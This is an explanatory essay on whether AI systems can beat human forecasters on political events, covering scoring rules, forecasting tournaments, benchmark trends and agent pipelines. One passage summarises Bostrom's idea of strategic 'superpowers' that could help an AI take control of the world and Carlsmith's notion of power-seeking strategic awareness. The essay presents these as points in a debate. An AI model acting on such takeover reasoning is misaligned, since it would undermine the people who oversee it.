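# Could AI systems outperform humans at modelling the world and forecasting political events, and what would change?

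## What is strategic forecasting, and how is skill at it measured?

Strategic forecasting means estimating the chances of political, military and economic outcomes, including outcomes that depend on one's own choices and on how opponents respond. A forecaster might estimate how likely a government is to fall this year, or how likely a border clash is to turn into a war and whether moving troops to the border would raise or lower that chance. Intelligence agencies, foreign ministries, armed forces and banks have long made such judgments, mostly in prose and mostly without measuring their accuracy. In the last few years, AI forecasters have also come into use. An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools and a surrounding program, that gives probabilities for future events. The best ones now score about as well as the most accurate people on standard test questions.

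A forecaster of either kind may work from a world model, an internal representation of actors, causes and facts used to infer what is happening and what would follow. An analyst who knows that a president depends on the army, that the army has gone unpaid for three months, and what unpaid armies have done elsewhere can answer questions nobody has asked her yet. Metaculus, an online platform that runs forecasting contests for people and AI systems, lists "implicit and explicit world modelling" among the things prediction requires. That seems right for hard questions, but a forecaster can do well on easy ones using only the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in comparable cases, with little idea why they happen. A good forecasting record is therefore only indirect evidence of a good world model.

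Talk of political foresight tends to run together four tasks: describing the present, predicting events, predicting the effects of actions, and choosing a strategy.

Analysts can be wrong about the present even if they are good at predicting what happens next. In 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A bipartisan commission later found that it had none and called the intelligence "dead wrong" (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Developing expert political judgment*).

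Predicting events means giving the probability that something, such as a Russian missile test, will happen by a certain date. The forecaster takes no part in the event, and the forecast can be checked once the date has passed.

Predicting the effects of an action is harder than predicting whether an event will happen, and much harder to check. It requires a causal forecast, which estimates what the action would bring about. A conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event given that another happens, can be badly misleading as a substitute. War may be more likely when a navy sends an aircraft carrier, because navies send carriers where war is already likely, even if sending the carrier lowers the risk. Causal forecasts are hard to check because if the carrier sails, nobody sees what would have happened had it stayed in port.

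Besides predicting events, choosing a strategy requires thinking of options, weighing their downsides against one's aims, and accounting for an opponent who is also making choices. Almost all the measured evidence on forecasting skill, in humans or machines, is about predicting events.

An autonomous forecaster would also pick its own questions, gather its own evidence and revise its view when something changed, without anyone asking. Contests mostly don't test these abilities. In Metaculus's contest in the second quarter of 2025, organisers supplied each question and the rules for settling it, and the bots had two hours to answer. The platform's own bots ran a single internet search, forecast five times from one prompt and combined the forecasts.

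Picking questions is a skill in its own right. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, language models in the company's trials presupposed data that did not exist, wrote ambiguous rules for settling questions, and missed the political context that would have made the answers useful. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in that finding. Some AI systems can now write checkable questions in bulk, but no standard test measures whether they can pick the few that matter to a minister.

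### Scoring a probability

Forecasts must be stated as numbers to be scored, because vague wording can't be shown to be wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told a conference in June 2026 that experts favour phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

Numerical forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a ceasefire 90%, a minister's resignation 60% and a coup 20%. The ceasefire happens, the minister stays, and there is no coup. The squared gaps are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, and their average is about 0.137. If the coup had happened, its squared gap would have been 0.64 and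 the average about 0.337, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% to every question. Older papers add up the squared gaps for "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question and gives a scale from 0 to 2.

The gap between the forecast and the outcome is squared because a simpler rule, awarding forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened, would reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of predicting whether a fair die will come up six. Under the simpler rule, a forecaster who honestly answers 17% scores 0.72 on average, while one who lowers the answer to 5% scores 0.80.

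The Brier score does not. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Only the second term depends on what she reports, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects a score of 0.16 if she reports 80%, 0.17 if she reports 90%, and 0.20 if she reports 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when a forecaster can get her best expected score only by reporting what she believes. The first term is part of the irreducible error, the forecasting error that would remain even after the best possible use of the available information. How large that error is in politics is an open question.

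A Brier score mixes two abilities. Calibration is the property that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution, or discrimination, is the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, use a standard decomposition:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability,

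where variability depends only on how often the events in the set occur. Take a set in which one event in five happens, about the mix among yes-or-no questions in the 2025 Metaculus contest. A forecaster who answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated, has no resolution at all, and scores 0.16. A second forecaster sorts the questions into two equal piles, says 35% for one and 5% for the other, and turns out to be right about both rates. She is equally well calibrated and scores 0.1375. All of her advantage is resolution, and that is the part a decision-maker would pay for.

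Squared probabilities mean little to most readers, so ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, now publishes a Brier Index instead. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100, one who always says 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain of the wrong answer scores 0. The three-question forecaster above scores 63. The score differs from the percentage of correct answers, since someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side every time but scores 51. Scoring above 50 can take little skill, as the person in the example who answers 20% to every question scores 60. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, October 2026) gave scores of 62.8 for ordinary people, 68.9 for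 superforecasters (people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems.

The index is not strictly proper because it takes a square root, as Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledged in a correction. With a single question, it depends only on the absolute gap between the forecast and the outcome, so forecasters can improve their expected score by exaggerating their probabilities. This distortion is already very small with ten independent questions. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before converting them to the index, so the conversion does not change the rankings.

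A bigger problem is that ForecastBench's forecasters have answered different questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about future events to avoid a weakness of backtesting, which means testing a forecaster on past events while trying to withhold everything published after the forecast date. A language model may already have seen some of the answers in its training data. The questions come from prediction markets and from data series such as monthly counts of protests in Niger, and the data questions look from a week to ten years ahead. New questions keep arriving, so the organisers adjust scores for difficulty. On market questions, they subtract the market price's squared error from the forecaster's, then rescale.

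That makes published values hard to compare across dates. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026 because the rescaling constant had changed. Their forecasts dated from 2024, and their adjusted score stayed the same.

Metaculus accounts for question difficulty by comparing forecasters on the same question. Its scores start from the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. This rule is also proper, and it penalises misplaced certainty more heavily than the Brier score does. The peer score is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everybody else's, so zero means average for that field. The head-to-head score makes the same comparison between two entrants. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* gives the formula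 as 100 × ln(bot's probability ÷ humans' probability) when the answer is yes. If the bots say 60%, the humans say 75% and the event happens, the bots get −22. If it does not happen, they get +47, because they gave that outcome a 40% chance and the humans gave it 25%.

Metaculus pays pro forecasters, who have proven records, to serve as the human benchmark in this comparison. It reported that the bot team averaged −1.25 against them in spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference was not statistically significant.

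An interval that wide is typical for 99 questions, because luck has a large effect on forecasting results and questions overlap. Metaculus gives the example of asking which of 15 countries will confirm cases of a new mpox strain. If the disease spreads, many of the answers will be yes, so the 15 questions provide less information than 15 unrelated ones. When Metaculus analysts gave overlapping questions less weight in 2024, one bot moved from 13th place to 6th.

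Skilled forecasters can score worse than unskilled ones on a single question. In September 2011 the organisers of a US tournament asked whether a government force would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer yes. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams scored 1.44 on that question and untrained people working alone scored 1.31, on a scale from 0 to 2 where higher is worse. Only a long run of questions could show that the trained teams' method was better.

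### The human record

Tetlock began scoring experts' predictions in the 1980s, after noticing that eminent Cold War analysts contradicted one another. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war between countries, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Those Tetlock called "foxes", who felt less need for a settled answer, did better than those he called "hedgehogs".

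The study measured how experts usually perform, with little reason to try harder, so it doesn't prove that political forecasting is hopeless, though people often cite it as proof. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that the study had no formal competition and no public winners, and that Tetlock had to promise wary professionals anonymity.

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year tournament in which five university-based teams submitted daily probabilities for questions the intelligence agencies had chosen. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Over the first two years, its best method for combining forecasts beat the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60% and the other teams by 40%.

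The project also ran experiments within the contest, randomly assigning volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. Tetlock and colleagues estimated gains of roughly 10% from recruiting and keeping better forecasters, 10% from training, 10% from teams or prediction markets, and 35% from better statistical methods for combining forecasts. These figures cannot be added together because each has its own baseline. The training gain is probably the most surprising, because the course took under an hour. It taught people to look for comparison classes, average several estimates and watch for common biases, and Chang and colleagues found that it improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in each of the four years.

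The combining method gave more weight to better forecasters and more recent forecasts, then "extremised" the result by pushing it away from 50%. If several people each reach 70% from different evidence, all their evidence together would usually justify more than 70%. AI forecasters also rely on combining forecasts.

After the first year the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, and put them into five elite teams. These were the original superforecasters. Many psychologists would have expected them to slide back towards the average, as lucky people do. They did not. Mellers and colleagues give these second-year scores, again on the 0-to-2 scale, where a permanent 50% on yes-or-no questions would earn 0.50:

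| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, alone | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Trained, in teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained forecasters working alone were in its last. Much of their lead came from better resolution. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts, found that individual skill more generally was surprisingly consistent over time and linked it to cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork.

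It is less clear how much of the superforecasters' edge came from talent. They were selected rather than randomly assigned, and they were grouped with able colleagues and given a flattering title at the same time. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they do not know how ordinary forecasters would have done with the same title. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. The people they outperformed were other volunteers, mostly well-educated Americans, rather than serving analysts with access to classified information.

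The effort superforecasters put in matters when AI systems are compared with them. ForecastBench's superforecaster baseline comes from 39 people who made their forecasts once, in July 2024, without teams or a chance to update.

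## Why might AI systems come to understand the world better than human analysts?

The usual argument that machines will overtake human analysts doesn't assume that they have any special feel for politics. It has five premises:

1. Human analysts can read, remember and recheck only a small part of what bears on their questions.
2. AI systems face much looser limits, and cheaper computing keeps loosening them.
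3. Those limits cause much of the error in human forecasts, so more reading and fuller analysis would reduce it.
4. Questions with known answers can train a machine to judge better.
5. AI systems are becoming more capable in general, and their forecasting improves along with everything else.

Hardly anyone disputes that people run out of time or that computers read quickly, but there is disagreement about whether human forecasts go wrong because people haven't read and analysed enough, and whether big political events happen often enough for a machine to learn from them.

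The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a broader version of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He listed six "cognitive superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world, including hacking, technology research and "strategizing". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains strategizing as the power to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) includes forecasting in its paraphrase of the skills Bostrom had in mind. He thought an AI that was good enough at AI research might build itself the skills it lacked. But he counted a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that only matched a few dozen superforecasters would fall far short.

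Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, sets a lower bar in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He says a planning system has "strategic awareness" if it can work out, about as well as people can, what would follow from gaining or keeping various kinds of power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned Bostrom's assumption that much greater intelligence brings much greater power. A machine could, for example, understand a country's politics better than anyone alive and still be unable to change them. Bostrom had likened a supercomputer's relation to people to a person's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked whether an elephant's relation to a mouse might be the better comparison.

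### What more computing power buys

An analyst who covers one country may track fifty linked estimates. Suppose she puts the chance of an early election at 40%, and the opposition's chance of winning one at 50%. That makes a 20% chance that the opposition comes to power this way. If a coalition partner then leaves the government and the chance of an early election rises to 70%, the 20% should become 35%, and her estimates for the budget and the troop deployment, which depend on who governs, should change too. People forget to make these updates or don't have time, but a program can make them every day.

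It also costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to put a team of superforecasters on a question, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But AI systems get 500 new questions from ForecastBench every two weeks.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers on what might follow human-level AI, lists six advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power. AI systems can take in information faster, think faster, hold more in memory, move from one computer to another, make exact copies of themselves, and pass experience directly between copies. All of these help with political analysis except moving between computers, which adds little.

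The report estimates that effective computing power grows about tenfold each year, through better hardware (1.5 times), higher spending (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). By the same estimates, better hardware and algorithms alone should cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. If that holds, research that costs $100 per question today would cost about 40 cents in four years, and a foreign ministry could afford to repeat it daily for a thousand questions.

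Some of these advantages, including memory, are weaker than they look. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked language models for past economic statistics and found precise knowledge of some recent figures but worse recall further back. The models also mixed up first published figures with later revisions. This matters for understanding politics because governments act on the first figure. A central bank that raised interest rates after a strong early estimate looks reckless to a reader who remembers only the weaker revised one. Systems with search tools can look up both figures, but only if they know that the first was revised.

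Running many copies of a model also helps less than the number of copies might suggest. Combining human forecasts works well partly because different people hold different evidence, whereas copies of one model that read the same pages hold the same evidence. Adding different systems has limits too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, a team of all 274 bots did much worse against the pro forecasters than a team of the best ten.

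Genewein and colleagues also report a deeper objection from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. He argues that people have to build compact models of the world and of one another because they can take in and give out information only slowly. A machine without that limit may never need such models, and so may never learn to build them. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI models trained on human writing do seem able to reason with human concepts, at least to a degree, but they leave open whether that is enough.

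### Can analysis replace judgment?

On one view, the best analysts succeed mainly through tacit knowledge, which is what they know from experience and can't easily put into words. Someone who has lived under an insecure government, or worked in a ministry, has a sense of how officials behave when the leader is ill. If forecasting depends mostly on that kind of knowledge, reading a million more pages than a human analyst won't help an AI system much.

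Robert de Neufville (2026), a forecaster, explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* why he changed his mind about whether AI could compete with human forecasters. In October 2024 his answer was "It looks like not yet". In July 2025 he argued in a post called "Language Models Still Can't Forecast" that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. Evidence from Lu (2025) supported this view. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that they appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than superforecasters.

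By August 2026 de Neufville thought AI forecasters were close to the best humans. One reason was that language models had started solving important open problems in mathematics, which removed his doubt that they could produce new insights. He also now thinks judgment matters less than he had supposed, because human forecasters often use it in place of analysis that would take too long. He still thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than people's, and that AI lacks the tacit knowledge that comes from living.

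One recent question in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, was about election results in Ethiopia. An agent built by the forecasting company Preseen read the election board's Amharic PDFs. A human forecaster who couldn't read Amharic or spare a week would probably have relied on a general sense of how such elections go. For another question, about the Pope's travel schedule, the agent monitored Vatican newsletters. De Neufville says a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week.

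He works with Preseen, and two questions are not much evidence. But Nate Silver, the election forecaster and one of the best-known sceptics about AI forecasting, also sees value in tedious research. In July 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies (Ep. 251)*, he described building a model of women's college basketball that required looking up injury data through individual web searches. He thought there was money in such work because "people are basically pretty lazy". Software can do hundreds of these searches without getting bored.

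There is also some evidence that deep knowledge of a subject improves forecasts less than one might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with specialists on 38 questions about subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear risk. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. If years in a field gave people much unwritten insight into what happens next, the specialists should have been more accurate. But the questions all resolved within about three years, and specialists may have more of an edge in a fast-moving crisis.

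Analysis can't replace facts that nobody has published. Silver recalled that betting markets had given Pope Leo no more than about a 1% chance before his election, because the bettors had no inside knowledge of the conclave. Analysts can learn from Vatican newsletters where a pope will travel, but not how cardinals intend to vote. An army's secret orders and what a president tells his brother are similarly hidden. An intelligence officer with good sources therefore has a real advantage over an AI system that reads the open web. It is less clearly an advantage for humans in general, because a government could give the AI system the officer's files, though the system would still lack anything the officer heard in conversation and never wrote down.

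AI systems that read everything also read other people's forecasts. The Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions going back to November 2024, and it did about as well as the market. But according to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the system wrote in its explanation for one decision that it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". An analyst who repeats the consensus will usually be right but will be no use when the consensus is wrong. Good Judgment gives the example of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures markets swung towards the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. The company's superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right.

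De Neufville says AI agents also sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much, or miss connections that other forecasters make. They can't use some web pages at all. He points out that people make most of these mistakes too, and the problem with web pages looks the easiest to fix.

### Learning from what happened

Silver doubted that anyone can learn a way of thinking from examples. He said that studying his partner's taste in art would probably give him a "B+" understanding, and that a B+ trader often loses in markets. A language model trained only on what analysts have written is in a similar position, and it learns their errors as well as their skill. If it were trained on the US intelligence judgments of 2002, it would falsely conclude that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

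Training on resolved questions could help AI systems surpass human experts, because their forecasts are scored against what happened rather than what the experts thought. There are plenty of such questions about small events, such as whether the Philippines would see more riots than usual in a 30-day period.

Large events, however, offer too few cases to show reliably which forecaster is better. Suppose the true chance of a coup in a certain type of country is 2% a year, and one forecaster says 2% while another says 4%. The better forecaster's expected lead in Brier score is only (0.04 − 0.02)² = 0.0004 per question, while luck makes the lead vary with a standard deviation of about 0.0056. It would take nearly 800 independent cases for the expected lead to reach twice its standard error. There have not been that many independent nuclear crises. Even for American presidential elections, Silver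 dates the polling record to Gallup's first poll in 1936, which gives only 23 cases up to 2024.

The rarity of major events such as coups is probably the most serious obstacle to AI systems understanding them deeply. It gives human analysts little advantage, though, because an analyst sees far fewer coups in a career than an AI system can read about. Both have to learn mostly from smaller events, and the skill may not carry over to major ones.

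Historical records have another weakness as training material. Genewein and colleagues note that a learner watching others act may not see the causes it needs to know about to make decisions. For example, a general might attack a town because a spy has told him it is empty, but the published history records only the attack and the victory. A machine trained on many such histories may learn that attacking towns works. It could still predict quite well what generals will do and how they will fare, but its advice to a general without a spy could be terrible.

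### Predictions of parity

The last premise, that forecasting improves as AI improves, is the easiest to check, because several people put dates on it.

Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen, who hosts the podcast, first disagreed about this in 2024. When they discussed it again in July 2025, Silver argued that forecasting differs from the fixed problems of a mathematics contest because the inputs keep changing, and pointed out that language models were very bad at poker. Cowen replied that superforecasters "just have good methods, and they're disciplined". He guessed that five of them could write a five-page prompt that would bring the next model up to their level.

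The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, projected AI forecasting progress from a trend line. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) gave the best model a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, and found that leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) updated the projection. In February 2026 the institute published a survey on when AI would beat the benchmark, which Good Judgment describes in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

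| Date of prediction | Who made it | When AI would match top human forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Silver | In at least 10 to 15 years |
| 2024 | Cowen | In 2 to 3 years |
| July 2025 | Silver | Earlier estimate "probably about right" |
| July 2025 | Cowen | In 1 to 2 years |
| October 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute | November 2026 (95% interval: December 2025 to January 2028) |
| January 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | November 2026 (95% interval: January 2026 to November 2027) |
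| February 2026 | Median superforecaster in survey | 2028 (to beat the benchmark) |
| February 2026 | Median expert in survey | 2030 (to beat the benchmark) |
| February 2026 | Median member of the public in survey | 2033 (to beat the benchmark) |

In January the institute also projected that AI systems would match superforecasters on data questions in June and on market questions in August. Both happened a month early. AI systems matched superforecasters on data questions in May 2026, and in July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that one system was slightly ahead on market questions and that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. At least on standard questions, Cowen was right and Silver was wrong by most of a decade.

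The trend was much less obvious elsewhere. In Metaculus's contests, the bot team's score against the pros fell from −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 to −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. Anyone extrapolating from those scores in July 2025, when Silver and de Neufville were both expressing doubts, would have predicted that the bots would fall further behind. In the next result Wilson gives, from spring 2026, the bots nearly tied with the pros. Toby Shevlane, whose company Mantic builds AI forecasters, had told de Neufville in November 2025 that within a few months it would no longer be clear that such systems were worse than the pros. He had a commercial interest in that prediction, but it was correct.

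Copying market prices distorted the ForecastBench trend but does not explain the improvement. GPT-4.5, the leading model in October 2025, had mostly copied the prices in its prompt, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Bastani and colleagues therefore looked at models that received no prices and found that they were improving faster on market questions, by 0.036 a year.

The survey medians now look late, although they are for beating the benchmark, and the July results showed a tie. Superforecasters gave the earliest date of the three groups, but some thought the milestone would mean little. One superforecaster pointed out that if enough AI systems keep trying, a system will eventually pass the mark by chance. Others said that AI does well where data is plentiful and struggles with geopolitical questions where data is sparse. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly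 Distributed*, likewise found that models' predictive ability varies sharply with the subject and the wording of the prompt.

When Cowen told Silver he was far too pessimistic, Silver began his answer with "It depends on how competitive the exercise is," a qualification the benchmark results don't address. In a competitive exercise such as poker, a player who notices a pattern in an opponent's bets will exploit it, whereas predicting riots in the Philippines doesn't change their course.

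## How does an AI system build and update its picture of a political situation?

On October 13, 2025, Nigerian university lecturers began what their union, ASUU, called a two-week warning strike. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on the language model Claude Opus 4.6 whether the union would go on to declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days, starting between October 15 and the end of the year. The agent could search only web pages saved at the time. Its published searches and notes show how such a system works through a political question.

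The agent started with the question's wording and noted that a strike that began before October 15 did not count, even if it continued afterwards. This ruled out the strike already under way. But after reading that this strike was in its seventh day, the agent concluded that the answer was already yes. Two steps later it noticed the start date and corrected itself. People also have trouble with question wording. According to FutureSearch, the company that ran the study, Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems.

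Once the wording is settled, the question splits into three parts: whether the talks will fail, whether the union will then call a new strike this year, and whether that strike will last a week. If the chances are 60%, 60% and 90%, multiplying them gives about 32%. Some systems write out sub-questions like these, but this agent never estimated the probability of each part. It ran ten searches and read seven pages, using what it found to choose later searches. For a base rate, it asserted that most recent warning strikes had led to indefinite ones, but it never searched for a count.

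The agent answered 72%, relying mainly on a statement by the union's president that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". At the same press conference, he had said that the union would meet again to decide. The agent recorded that condition in its notes but left it out of its final reasoning. The union suspended the strike on October 22 and signed an agreement with the government in December. A stronger system built by FutureSearch had given a probability of 30%, on the grounds that there had been progress on five of the union's seven demands, the union habitually gave the government several weeks' grace, and universities would close for Christmas.

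A 72% forecast should fail 28% of the time, so the outcome alone doesn't prove that this one was bad. But dropping the union's condition was a mistake regardless of the outcome.

### Ten drafts and a supervisor

A second run of the same agent gave 75%, so repetition wouldn't have corrected this forecast. Repetition does help on average, because the agent finds different pages and settles on different base rates in each run. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that relies heavily on repetition.

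Ten agents, all running on OpenAI's o3 model, research the question separately. A supervisor agent reads their reasoning, lists the points on which they disagree, and searches again to settle them. On the Nigerian question, one agent's reasoning might include the claim that warning strikes usually escalate, and another's that the union usually waits, and the supervisor would look up the record. The supervisor's revised probability replaces the average of the ten agents' probabilities only if the supervisor reports high confidence in the change. Finally, a formula moves the resulting probability further from 50%.

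Alur and colleagues tested many of these choices on 498 ForecastBench questions, where lower Brier scores are better:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Searches all written at the start | 0.1174 |
| Agents choose searches as they go, ten runs averaged | 0.1140 |
| One run chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Supervisor picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor writes its own number without searching | 0.1168 |
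| Supervisor searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Ten runs averaged, then pushed away from 50% | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 |

A model asked to weigh up the ten forecasts did worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor helped only when it could look things up. Alur and colleagues also give 0.1076 as the score of the complete system, so it is hard to tell how much the supervisor adds once the final adjustment is made. The system's lead over the superforecasters is not statistically significant.

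Search matters much more for fresh questions. On 64 live market questions that closed in August 2025, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

In backtests, though, search can also leak the answer. When the team asked a search service about shares in the company Tapestry with a cutoff of July 2024, the service returned a price from July 2025. They estimated that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the cutoff. To test the effect, they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question that had five or more suspect results. The score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166, so leakage probably explains little of the system's success.

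The system did less well against markets with serious trading. On 322 questions about politics, economics and technology, each forecast at five dates, it scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106, where lower is better. But a weighted average of about two-thirds market price and one-third system forecast scored 0.106, better than either alone. If the market price implies 60% and the system forecasts 75%, the average is about 65%. The gain over the market is small, but it means the system picked up something traders had missed, or at least made different mistakes, so a ministry that already watches the markets could benefit from adding the system's forecasts.

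The company Cassi, whose system slightly outscored superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions in July 2026, uses a similar pipeline. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the system writes sub-questions and search queries, gathers current material, and filters it for relevance and date. Several different models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast. The main difference is that Cassi combines different models, whereas the AIA Forecaster runs one model ten times. Liptay and colleagues' results suggest that mixing models may help. On 1,367 questions, they averaged four forecasts, two from the Opus agent and one each from agents built on Google's and OpenAI's models. The average scored 0.125, against 0.130 for a single Opus run, though some of that gain may come from averaging alone. Cassi has not published enough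 detail to show which of its steps matter most.

### Averaging and stretching

Many systems average forecasts as log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60. The step from 90% to 99% is large on this scale, as it should be, because justifying that step takes a lot of evidence.

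The usual formula for combining *n* forecasts is

log-odds of the result = *d* × (average log-odds of the *n* forecasts),

where *d* is a stretching factor. Suppose three runs give 60%, 70% and 90%. Their log-odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 2.20, which average 1.15, or 76%. The ordinary average is 73%. With *d* = √3, about 1.73, the log-odds become 1.99 and the forecast becomes 88%. The AIA Forecaster stretches the ordinary average or the supervisor's number instead, a method known as Platt scaling, and would get 85% from the same three runs.

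Stretching forecasts helps only if they were too close to 50%. In the example, moving from 76% to 88% improves the expected Brier score only if events like this one happen more than 82% of the time, the midpoint of the two. Stretching also makes a forecast worse if it was on the wrong side of 50%.

The usual reason for pushing combined human forecasts closer to 0% or 100% is that different people hold different evidence, which applies less to ten runs of one model. The better reason to do this with AI forecasts is that AI systems hedge. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models mostly gave more cautious probabilities than prediction markets, even with the market prices in their prompts. Alur and colleagues also found this hedging, and suspect that it comes from training on human ratings of answers.

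They took √3 from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to their own questions, to avoid inflating their results. Stretching also improves superforecasters' scores, but the AIA Forecaster stayed ahead even when the team used the factor that most improved the superforecasters' scores. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, reports that a fitted version of Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of Metaculus's bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, about the size of the gap between the AIA Forecaster and the liquid markets. But Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, found that the correction made almost no difference to his system, which runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

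### Revising a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the right way to revise a probability when news arrives:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how probable the news would be if the answer were yes, divided by how probable it would be if the answer were no. Take the suspension of the Nigerian strike on October 22. Suppose the union would suspend its warning strike in 20% of the cases where it later held a new one that year, and in 60% of the cases where it didn't. The ratio is one-third. A forecaster at 72% has odds of 2.57, which fall to 0.86, or 46%. A forecaster at 30% falls to 12.5%. In log-odds both have moved down by the same 1.10.

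Language models usually read the news and write a new number without doing this calculation. Murphy's system makes the process more orderly by having the model keep a short record with a probability, a level of confidence, evidence for and against, and open questions, and revise it after each search. Removing the record lowered the system's Brier Index score by 3.0 points, while removing web search lowered it by 4.6.

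In one of Murphy's examples, the question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one of five runs, the model's forecast started at 50% and dropped to 5% because attempts to rename places usually fail. It jumped to 65% when the model found President Trump's order and found that Google Maps had changed its label. Seven steps later, the model found that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images. Its final forecast was 28%, and WorldAtlas did not show the name before the deadline.

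By Bayes' rule, going from 5% to 65% requires evidence about 35 times as likely if the answer is "yes" as if it is "no". The order was months old, so the model was correcting a careless initial estimate. The other four runs took different search paths and reached different forecasts.

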